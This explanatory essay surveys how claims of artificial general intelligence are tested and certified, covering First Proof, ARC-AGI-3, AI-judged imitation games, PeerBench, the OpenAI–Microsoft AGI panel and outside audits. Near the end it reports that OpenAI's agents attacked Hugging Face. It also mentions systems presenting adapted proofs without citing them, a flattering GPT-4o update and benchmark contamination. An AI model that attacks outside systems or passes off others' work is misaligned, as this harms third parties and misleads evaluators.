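Even a long interview with experts rewards a machine for resembling a person. The Loebner Prize was a competition that staged Turing tests. Ng (2026) recalls in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* that programs had to imitate human typing errors to fool its judges, and that this perhaps mattered more than showing intelligence. The judges took typing errors as a sign of a person, although making them requires no intelligence. The slangy persona that helped GPT-4.5 pass a Turing test in 2025 worked in much the same way. Better judges will look for different signs, and developers will then have a reason to imitate those.

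Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, proposed a different task in January 2026. In his Turing-AGI Test, the subject is either an AI system or a skilled professional, working through an internet-connected computer with a web browser and video-call software. A judge designs several days of work and does not reveal it beforehand. For example, the subject might train as a call centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

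Ng wants to keep the task secret mainly because developers tune their systems, at least indirectly, to published tests. He also thinks a fixed set of questions measures only a narrow part of intelligence, whereas a judge who can set any task can probe how general the system is. The training period tests whether the subject can learn a job and remember it for several days, which few other tests do.

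A system can pass a test on one job and still be unable to do many others. One that could do 70% of remote jobs would pass a test on a single randomly chosen job 70% of the time, but would pass ten such tests in a row only about 3% of the time. Ng does not say how many jobs a system must do, how many judges should take part, whether they may use AI, or how they should decide that two subjects worked equally well. Customers' ratings of the calls, for instance, could favour a flattering machine, whereas flattery would have less effect on the share of problems solved.

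A judge can reduce the room for opinion by building known difficulties into the test. Hawkins (2025), in *Improving AGI Evaluation*, suggests an office job in which the subject processes documents according to a manual that contains a few conflicting rules. When rules conflict, the subject should ask for more information or refer the case to a manager. The most demanding version gives no warning that conflicts exist. A judge who planted the conflicts knows which cases have no answer and can mark them without relying on an impression.

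### First Proof

Mathematicians have run a demanding test of this general kind, First Proof, three times. It uses problems from mathematical research, where experts can usually agree on whether an answer is right. For the first round, in February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published *First Proof* (2026), a paper with ten questions that had come up in their own work. They had solved each question but had never made the answers public, so no AI system could look them up. The answers were proofs, and one question can have many correct proofs, so they thought that human experts had to grade them.

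Anyone could try the ten problems for about a week, and nobody formally graded the results. The FAS Current's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* reports that AI systems together solved at least six. However, some solutions were nearly impossible to check, and the organisers could not always tell how much mathematicians had guided the AI systems.

The organisers therefore took control of the testing. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure they used from March to June.

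1. Mathematicians submitted unpublished problems that they had solved in eight pages or less, and another expert checked each solution.
2. The mathematicians tried their problems on several leading models. Those models solved none of the ten problems that the organisers selected.
3. The organisers ran four AI systems themselves, giving each 24 hours and no human input.
4. They replaced the systems' names with animal names and gave each solution to two or three referees from a group of 30 experts.
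5. The referees rated each solution as essentially flawless or in need of minor revisions, both of which counted as a pass, or as needing major revisions or deserving rejection. The editors then settled on one verdict.

When referees were unsure whether an error was minor, they asked themselves whether they would trust a knowledgeable mathematician to correct it without a second review. If not, the solution needed major revisions and did not pass.

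The best system, ProofCouncil, passed six problems. It is a harness (software that runs one or more AI models and organises their work) from a team led by researchers at ETH Zurich. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles each passed five, and a harness from Princeton passed one.

These scores don't measure what share of research mathematics the systems could do. The organisers looked for problems that the earlier models could not solve, so a random sample of research problems might have been easier. A pass also didn't always mean that a system had found the main idea itself. Problem 2 was a variation on a theorem about paper Möbius strips that its author, Richard Schwartz, had already proved. Three systems solved it by adapting his published proof, and two of them did not cite it. The referees objected strongly, but the rules did not let them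 fail a correct and comprehensible solution for bad citations. Schwartz estimated that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, while someone who did not might need years.

In October the organisers tested five systems on ten new problems. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), referees now scored correctness, clarity and credit to earlier work separately. They could also give negative scores, to discourage systems from submitting wrong answers. First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil had solved nine problems and GPT-6 Astra had solved seven. Each problem was solved by at least one system.

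That human verdict on Astra is impressive, but it covers a small part of a claim to general intelligence. First Proof tests only the last stage of mathematical research, after someone has chosen the question and defined its terms. The organisers say they do not yet know how to test whether a system can come up with interesting questions or useful definitions.

The results also lack a human score for comparison. Castelvecchi (2026) reported the June results for Nature in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, but the people in the headline did not take the same test. Each problem's author had solved that one problem, after a few hours to several months of work. Nobody measured how many of the ten problems a single mathematician could solve in 24 hours, and most would probably solve very few outside their own field.

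First Proof accepts unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose systems it tests. It does not use the money to pay its editors or directors, but some of it supports the referees' research. Outsiders can look for favouritism using the anonymous solutions and published referee reports. Every system also had to use publicly available models. Castelvecchi notes that this excluded Google's Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in June, so First Proof could not check a company's claim about an unreleased model.

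### An imitation game with AI judges

*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a version of Turing's game that any two interactive systems can play. The test of whether system A can imitate system B uses B as the judge. B talks either to another copy of itself or to A pretending to be B, with equal probability, and guesses which. A passes if B is right no more than half the time, plus a small margin chosen in advance. This is close to Turing's original game if B is a person, but in the experiments the judge was always a language model.

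The experiment used nine models and 2,160 games. Ranking the models by their success as imitators and judges gave roughly the same order as ordinary benchmarks, although the game has no fixed questions. Models that were good at one role were not always good at the other. GPT-5.4 fooled other models 91% of the time, but as a judge it was right only 55% of the time.

Smaller experiments varied the length of the conversation. When Gemini 3.1 Pro imitated Claude Opus 4.6, Claude detected the imitation 40% of the time after one exchange and 90% after three or more. When Gemini imitated Ministral 8B, a much smaller model, Ministral missed the imitation nearly every time, however long the conversation. Extra time helped only when the judge could use it, which may be why tripling the length of Jones and Bergen's games did not help their human judges.

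A system can also fail this game for reasons unrelated to its ability. Mitropolsky and colleagues describe a judge that asks for a password stored in every copy of itself. A far more capable imitator would fail because it did not know the password. Human judges do something similar when they ask about the smell of a school canteen.

### How the designs compare

The table sets the five designs side by side.

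| Design | Judge | Duration | Task | Machine help for judges | Pass rule | Run so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil–Kapor wager | Three people | Two hours per interview, 24 hours per trial | Text conversation | Banned | Two of three judges call the computer human, and its median rank matches or beats two of three foils | Bet still open in October 2025 |
| Metaculus test | Experts on AI, number not fixed | At least two hours | Conversation in any medium | Not specified | Half the judges rate the AI above a fifth of the people | Question still open in October 2025 |
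| Ng's Turing-AGI Test | A person who designs the work | Several days | Remote work, secret until the test | Not specified | The AI works as well as a skilled human | Not when Ng proposed it in January 2026 |
| First Proof | Two or three expert referees per solution | 24 hours per system, then two days of review | Ten research problems in mathematics | Not specified for referees; problem authors use AI for screening | Set for each problem; no overall pass mark | February, June and October 2026 |
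| Mitropolsky and colleagues' game | A copy of the AI that the other system imitates | Usually a few exchanges | Imitating another AI | The judge is a machine | The judge does little or no better than chance | 2,160 games in 2026 |

Experts' time is the main expense in every design with human judges. A single trial of the wager takes 24 hours of the judges' time and 18 hours of the foils', so a session of three trials takes 126 hours, not counting preparation and supervision. In October, First Proof brought 30 reviewers together for two days, or 60 working days in all. Running GPT-6 Astra on the ten problems cost $36. Ng's test could take more of people's time than the wager or First Proof, because a judge has to invent several days of work and a skilled professional has to do it too. Mitropolsky and colleagues' game takes no one's time once it is set up.

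More judges are needed when the verdict depends on an impression. First Proof needed only two or three per solution because referees can point to the line where a proof fails. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery (2026)* lists all the referees' recommendations from June. The referees agreed on whether a solution should pass for 38 of the 39 solutions, whereas the two NeurIPS committees disagreed about 23% of conference papers. The First Proof referees could ask one another mathematical questions, which may have brought their opinions closer, but such high agreement still suggests that three people are enough to judge a short proof. Three are too few for the wager, where a perfect imitation would fail almost half of all trials.

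Tests that rely on secrecy are hard to repeat. Once First Proof publishes its problems, nobody can be sure that a later model has not seen the answers, so each round uses new problems. Abouzaid and colleagues estimated in February that a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable ones a year. ProofCouncil's rise from six passes in June to nine in October probably reflects real progress, but the problems, the scoring and the permitted length of the human proofs also changed, and a server error in June left it without an answer to one problem. Ng's test is also hard to repeat, because two judges might set jobs of very different difficulty.

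Other researchers can rerun old problems, but they cannot easily reproduce the human judging. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports later runs of its system, Ansatz, on both sets. It counts ten passes on the June problems, including one partial solution, and nine full solutions on the October ones. For October, a language model compared the system's conclusions with the published answers but did not review the proofs. A right conclusion can rest on a faulty proof, so these scores are not equivalent to First Proof's.

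The same team's records show how much a separate reviewer can matter. In one version of the system, the AI agents that proposed intermediate results also reviewed them and rejected only 3 of 831. A fresh AI reviewer then re-examined 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20.

The designs differ most in whether they can detect ability beyond the judge's own. The wager and the Metaculus test can't detect it, because judges can tell that a machine is not human if it is obviously better than people. Ng's test can detect it in some jobs, since a judge can count how many customers' problems the machine solved even if the judge could never solve them so quickly. Mitropolsky and colleagues hope that their game will work when people can no longer evaluate the systems, but Ministral's failure against Gemini suggests that a weak AI judge has much the same trouble as a weak human one.

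First Proof shows that experts can recognise work better than their own, at least when it is short. On a June problem about random processes, ProofCouncil took a different approach from the authors' and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the solution essentially flawless. Reading a proof was easier than finding one, but one referee still found the arguments in another system's flawless proof quite difficult to check line by line.

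Longer proofs are much harder for people to judge. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that AI companies have released many papers that people find almost impossible to follow. In October OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. First Proof's 30 referees met for two days in June and gave 100 recommendations on solutions of at most 12 pages each, so on average a referee read no more than 20 pages a day. At that rate, a single expert would need at least 57 working days to read 1,147 pages. Later parts of a long proof often depend on earlier ones, so dividing the pages among more readers would save less time than it seems.

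A proof checker could verify the steps instead, but people would still need to know which proof it had checked. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof does not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, a mathematician who read the paper and trusted the Lean check would have been relying on a check of a different proof.

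## Organisations that have undertaken to check claims of general intelligence

First Proof's referees judged only mathematics. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft promised that a group of experts would decide whether OpenAI had built AGI, which is a much broader task.

### The OpenAI–Microsoft panel

The panel grew out of a commercial contract. Microsoft became the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's "pre-AGI" technologies when it invested in the company in 2019, so the two companies needed a way to tell when AGI had arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces their successive answers. According to documents reported by The Information, a 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only once OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. A system could meet that condition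 by doing one very profitable thing, and strong competitors might keep a broadly capable system from meeting it.

OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October 2025 that it would still decide when to declare AGI, but that an independent expert panel would then verify the declaration. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would also keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first.

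OpenAI stood to gain if the expert panel confirmed that it had achieved AGI, while Microsoft stood to gain if the panel rejected the claim, although it also owned about 27% of OpenAI and would share in its success. A panel acceptable to both companies might have been reasonably balanced, but outsiders could not tell because the companies never published its members, criteria or methods. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reported that the companies would appoint the experts themselves, and its *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* criticised the lack of public standards and independent oversight. Outsiders also could not tell whether the experts would test the system themselves, rely on OpenAI's results or use AI to help them. The announced procedure began only when OpenAI declared AGI, so nobody else could use it to request a verdict.

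In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI stated jointly that their contractual definition of AGI, and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it, had not changed. The statement did not include the definition.

Two months later the panel lost most of its purpose. On 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products, which was to remain exclusive until AGI, became non-exclusive immediately. Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies.

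Under the published terms, the panel's verdict could still end Microsoft's rights to research methods early. The October agreement tied those rights to the verdict, and the April announcement mentions neither the rights nor the panel. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the Astra launch in September that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore", a remark that TechTrenches quotes from Axios. If he meant the whole contract, the panel has nothing left to decide.

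Brockman welcomed the AGI era 129 days after the amendment, without a panel's verdict to support him. TechTrenches points out that the launch materials also left out GDPval, OpenAI's test of economically valuable work. A high score would not have proved that Astra met the Charter's definition of AGI, because GDPval's tasks are much shorter than whole jobs. But GDPval is the closest OpenAI has to a test of that definition, so a panel applying the definition would have had good reason to ask for the result.

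### ARC Prize's games and players

The nonprofit ARC Prize has published far more about its methods. François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded it in 2024 to run tests based on Chollet's definition of intelligence. Its latest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of 135 puzzle games on a grid of coloured squares. Players are told which actions are available but have to work out the rules and the goal.

Human designers at ARC Prize's own studio invent the games. They avoid letters, numbers and cultural symbols, so that a player needs only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how software then checks the games for faults. One program makes up to a million random moves to confirm that nobody can pass any level after the introductory one by luck. To check that two games are different enough, the designers consider a single program that could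 solve both. If it is less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games are probably too similar.

Next, members of the public play the games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes sessions with 458 people at a testing centre in San Francisco. Participants earned about $130 for each 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. They had one attempt at each game and received the same information as the AI systems. ARC Prize revised or removed games that proved too hard.

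ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that each game was beaten by at least two of the people who tried it, usually about ten, not that a typical person can beat them all. On the 25 public games, players completed 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten people who tried the easiest game beat it, but only 2 of 14 beat the hardest.

A program does the scoring. It counts the moves a system makes on each level and compares them with a human baseline, using a formula that The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains:

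level score = (human moves / AI moves)<sup>2</sup>

If the baseline is 20 moves and the system takes 40, the ratio of one half is squared and the system scores 25% for that level. Squaring heavily penalises systems that rely on trial and error. Only moves in the game count, so a system can take any amount of time between them.

ARC Prize originally used the second-best human player as the baseline, but changed it to the median because a lucky early choice could give one player an unusually low count. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115% so that one weak level would not spoil an otherwise excellent result.

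The median covers only players who completed the level. A system that scores 100% has therefore done considerably better than a typical member of the public, who would fail many of the games. This is a demanding standard for a claim that a system matches ordinary people.

### Keeping the games hidden

A system that has practised a game beforehand doesn't have to learn it during the test, so ARC Prize keeps most of its games secret. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* divides the games into three sets. Anyone can play the public games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set and uses a private set, which very few people can see, for its competition.

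The middle set is only semi-private because commercial models run on their developers' servers, and ARC Prize has to send the games there. It requires developers to agree not to keep the data but accepts that some may leak over time. It checks for leaks by comparing scores on the public and hidden games, and releases a new version of the test roughly every year.

Secrecy also fails if the hidden tasks are too much like the public ones. A developer can generate millions of similar tasks and train a model on them without seeing the hidden set. *ARC-AGI-3* states that the foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier tests, intentionally or not. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3, the instructions did not mention ARC and gave colours only as numbers. The model's reasoning still matched the numbers to the right colours, which suggests that it had seen a lot of ARC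 material in training.

### One model, two scores

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses (the software around the model). With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses the developer's context management. OpenAI's keeps Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's context management.

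The gap remained in November, when GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%. The table combines figures from ARC Prize, ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard harness | Developer's context management |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

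Changing the harness changes which model comes first. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points with the standard harness but loses by about 2 when each model uses its developer's context management.

There is a reasonable case for each harness. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so a model that loses its reasoning after every move has a disadvantage that human players did not. But the standard harness gives every model the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to cope with them. Reporting both scores seems right, provided readers compare scores from the same harness. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web acknowledges that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that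 harness, still far above Sol's score.

OpenAI had some influence on how ARC Prize came to accept the second harness. In July 2026 it reran GPT-5.6 Sol with its own context management and raised the score from 7.8% to 38.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet ruled out any harness built for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to all of a developer's customers. He also mentioned "a lot of back and forth with OpenAI" about how best to test its models. A developer may well know how to get the best from its own model, but these discussions also give it some say in how that model is tested.

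Astra did very well on ARC Prize's main measure. In one run with OpenAI's context management, it needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize accepted that Astra had exceeded human efficiency but declined to call it AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not think they reflect how open-ended the real world is. Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web.

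ARC Prize had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so this was not a new standard, though it might look like one because ARC Prize had earlier called its human results the "receipt" showing that AGI had not arrived. A low score can be evidence against AGI even if a high score is not sufficient evidence for it. If AGI means being able to learn any skill a human can, one simple game that people can learn and a system cannot is enough to refute a claim of AGI, while success at 135 games leaves many other skills untested.

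ARC Prize's reports on ARC-AGI-3 do not specify a result that would lead it to confirm a claim of general intelligence. Faisal reports that its next test, planned for early 2027, will require systems to come up with new ideas. A program can count moves, but people still have to choose the games and the harness, provide the baseline and decide what the score means.

### PeerBench and tests run by a community

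Anyone who relies on ARC Prize's scores has to trust one organisation to choose good games and keep them secret. In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) propose dividing this work among many people. Most of their complaints concern people and companies rather than AI judges, despite the paper's subtitle, "Don't Let AI be its Own Judge". Developers can train models on public test questions and then publish only their best results. In an audit the paper cites, GPT-4 supplied hidden answers from the MMLU knowledge test 57% of the time, much more often than expected by chance.

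Test designers can also favour a model without meaning to. Suppose two models each solve half of all possible tasks, but a designer keeps only tasks that the first solves and the second fails. The first will score 100% and the second zero, although they are equally able.

Wohnig and colleagues compare their alternative to a supervised school exam. They built a prototype called PeerBench, which works roughly as follows.

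1. A contributor writes a secret test and a program to score the answers. The system records a digital fingerprint of both, which will no longer match if anyone changes them.
2. A central server arranges for every registered model to take the test. The contributor records the answers and runs the scoring program.
3. At least three randomly assigned reviewers see small samples of the test, check the scoring and rate the test's quality from −1 to 2.
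4. The server combines the results into a score for each model, giving better tests more weight.
5. The server eventually retires the test and publishes it with the models' answers, so that anyone can compare it with the fingerprint. Retired tests never count towards later scores.

In the ideal version, contributors and reviewers also pay a deposit, which they lose if they cheat.

A test's weight depends on its quality and on its contributor's reputation:

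weight = 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × reputation

Reputation counts for at most 2 in this formula, and a test gets no weight if the formula gives a negative result. Suppose two contributors each have a reputation of 1, and reviewers rate their tests 1.5 and 0.5. The weights are 1.35 and 0.65. A model that scores 40% on the better test and 80% on the other gets 53% overall, compared with 60% if both tests counted equally.

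Wohnig and colleagues describe the formula as open to change, and it probably gives reputation too much influence. A test that reviewers rate 0 still receives a weight of 0.6 if its contributor has the highest reputation, more than the 0.56 given to a test rated 0.8 from a contributor with no reputation.

Reviewers earn their own reputation by agreeing with the consensus. This discourages careless or malicious ratings, but it also penalises a reviewer who notices a flaw that everyone else has missed. Agreement is an imperfect measure of accuracy, as it is when researchers test an AI judge against fallible experts.

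The fingerprint cannot guarantee secrecy either, because it shows whether a contributor has changed a test but not whether they have shown it to a developer. Wohnig and colleagues hope to catch such leaks by comparing scores across contributors, since a model that did suspiciously well on one person's tests would stand out. Developers also receive the questions when their models take a test, as they do with ARC Prize's semi-private games. The fairest arrangement would be to give all models a new test at the same time and never use it again. That would require a constant supply of good tests, so the prototype mostly scores models on request.

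PeerBench would largely remove developers' control over testing, but AI could still help judge the results. Its published rules do not forbid a scoring program from calling an AI judge, or a reviewer from asking a chatbot for an opinion. PeerBench would rank models and give them separate scores for subjects such as mathematics and coding, but people would still have to decide whether any of those scores amounted to general intelligence.

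### Who may define, certify and revise

Even a well-run test can rely on a definition that somebody chose for their own benefit. Aguilera Briones, who found that different AGI definitions led to different verdicts on the same systems, also proposes auditing the people and institutions behind a definition. The audit covers who wrote the definition, who has an interest in the verdict, who certifies that a system has met the definition, whether outsiders can verify or appeal the decision, and who may revise the rules. The table applies these questions to the OpenAI–Microsoft panel and ARC Prize.

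| Question | OpenAI–Microsoft panel, as announced in 2025 | ARC Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the definition? | The definition is in the companies' contract and unpublished | ARC Prize, which publishes it |
| Who has an interest in the verdict? | OpenAI in a yes, Microsoft mainly in a no | AI developers, some of which donate to ARC Prize |
| Who certifies? | The panel, once OpenAI declares AGI | ARC Prize certifies scores but not AGI |
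| Can outsiders verify or appeal? | No published procedure | They can inspect the test code and public games, but not the hidden games |
| Who may revise the rules? | The two companies | ARC Prize, which announced its changes to the scoring |

The audit deliberately produces no score. Aguilera Briones does not treat a company's interest in the verdict as proof that its definition of AGI is wrong, and such a company could write an excellent one. But a technically good definition does not make up for letting the company that benefits from certification carry it out.

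The last question in the table matters because OpenAI and Microsoft were able to remove most of the consequences of the panel's verdict by private agreement, before any panel had given one. ARC Prize changed its human baseline after seeing nearly a million scores from the public games, which could also invite suspicion, but it explained its reasons and reported that the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

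Published rules also let outsiders notice when an organisation departs from them. ARC Prize's policy limits each test run to $10,000, but every Astra run in its September report cost more than $17,000. Neither document explains the difference, though it doesn't make the scores wrong. Outsiders could not have noticed a similar departure by the OpenAI–Microsoft panel, because its rules are not public.

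Governments could face the same problem if they wrote AGI into law, because a country that adopted a company's definition would let that company influence when the law applied. Aguilera Briones argues that a country needs to be able to contest, certify and revise such definitions through publicly accountable institutions. Letting a national ministry or a favoured domestic company set the definition would not be enough, because they have interests too.

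### Independence from the developer and independence from AI

People who call for "independent" checks of AI can mean independent of the developer, so that the developer cannot control who does the checking, what they see or what they conclude. They can also mean independent of AI, with a verdict that does not rely on an AI system's judgement.

Calls for outside audits mainly concern control by the developer. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote such audits, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. He and more than 30 other researchers propose four "AI Assurance Levels" in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Level 1 roughly matches current practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access to models. Level 4 would give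 countries enough assurance to base international agreements on it.

AVERI's levels concern safety and security rather than general intelligence, but grading assurance would suit claims of AGI too. An auditor who can use only the finished product may be unable to tell whether a model solved a problem or had seen the answer in training. Searching the training data would give the auditor a much better chance of finding out.

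OpenAI's latest arrangements show how a developer can limit outside checkers. On 16 November 2026 it announced that four research organisations would assess its safety work: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the published terms let OpenAI withhold information from Apollo to protect security or intellectual property and choose which employees its assessors may interview. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but others have made similar criticisms. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's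 internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no established standards for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

A developer can control a check even when the check doesn't use AI. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the flattering GPT-4o update, but the company decided how much weight to give those doubts and launched it anyway. A panel of distinguished experts would have the same weakness if the developer chose its members and controlled what they saw.

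ARC Prize does not rely on AI for scoring, because a program counts the moves without exercising judgement. Its independence from developers is good but incomplete. It discloses donations from AI companies, gives donors no access to hidden games and requires staff with a personal interest in a company to stay out of decisions about it. Three outside academics review its methods, though not every result. But it depends on developers to run their models and protect its games. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, praised Astra as "the best model we've ever tested" in OpenAI's launch announcement. The scores may well justify the praise, but it is awkward for the head of a testing organisation to appear in a developer's publicity.

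Outside checkers can also depend heavily on AI. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had so much material to review that they delegated a great deal of the analysis to AI agents. Their report acknowledged that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones. One of the team, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

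The team was investigating a security incident, but anyone checking a claim of AGI could face the same choice between reading only a small part of the evidence and letting AI read the rest. More time and staff would help, as would having people check a random sample of the agents' work. If outside checkers analyse the evidence with the developer's own model, they again depend on the developer, which their appointment was supposed to prevent. A model from another company would avoid that, although it might make some of the same mistakes.
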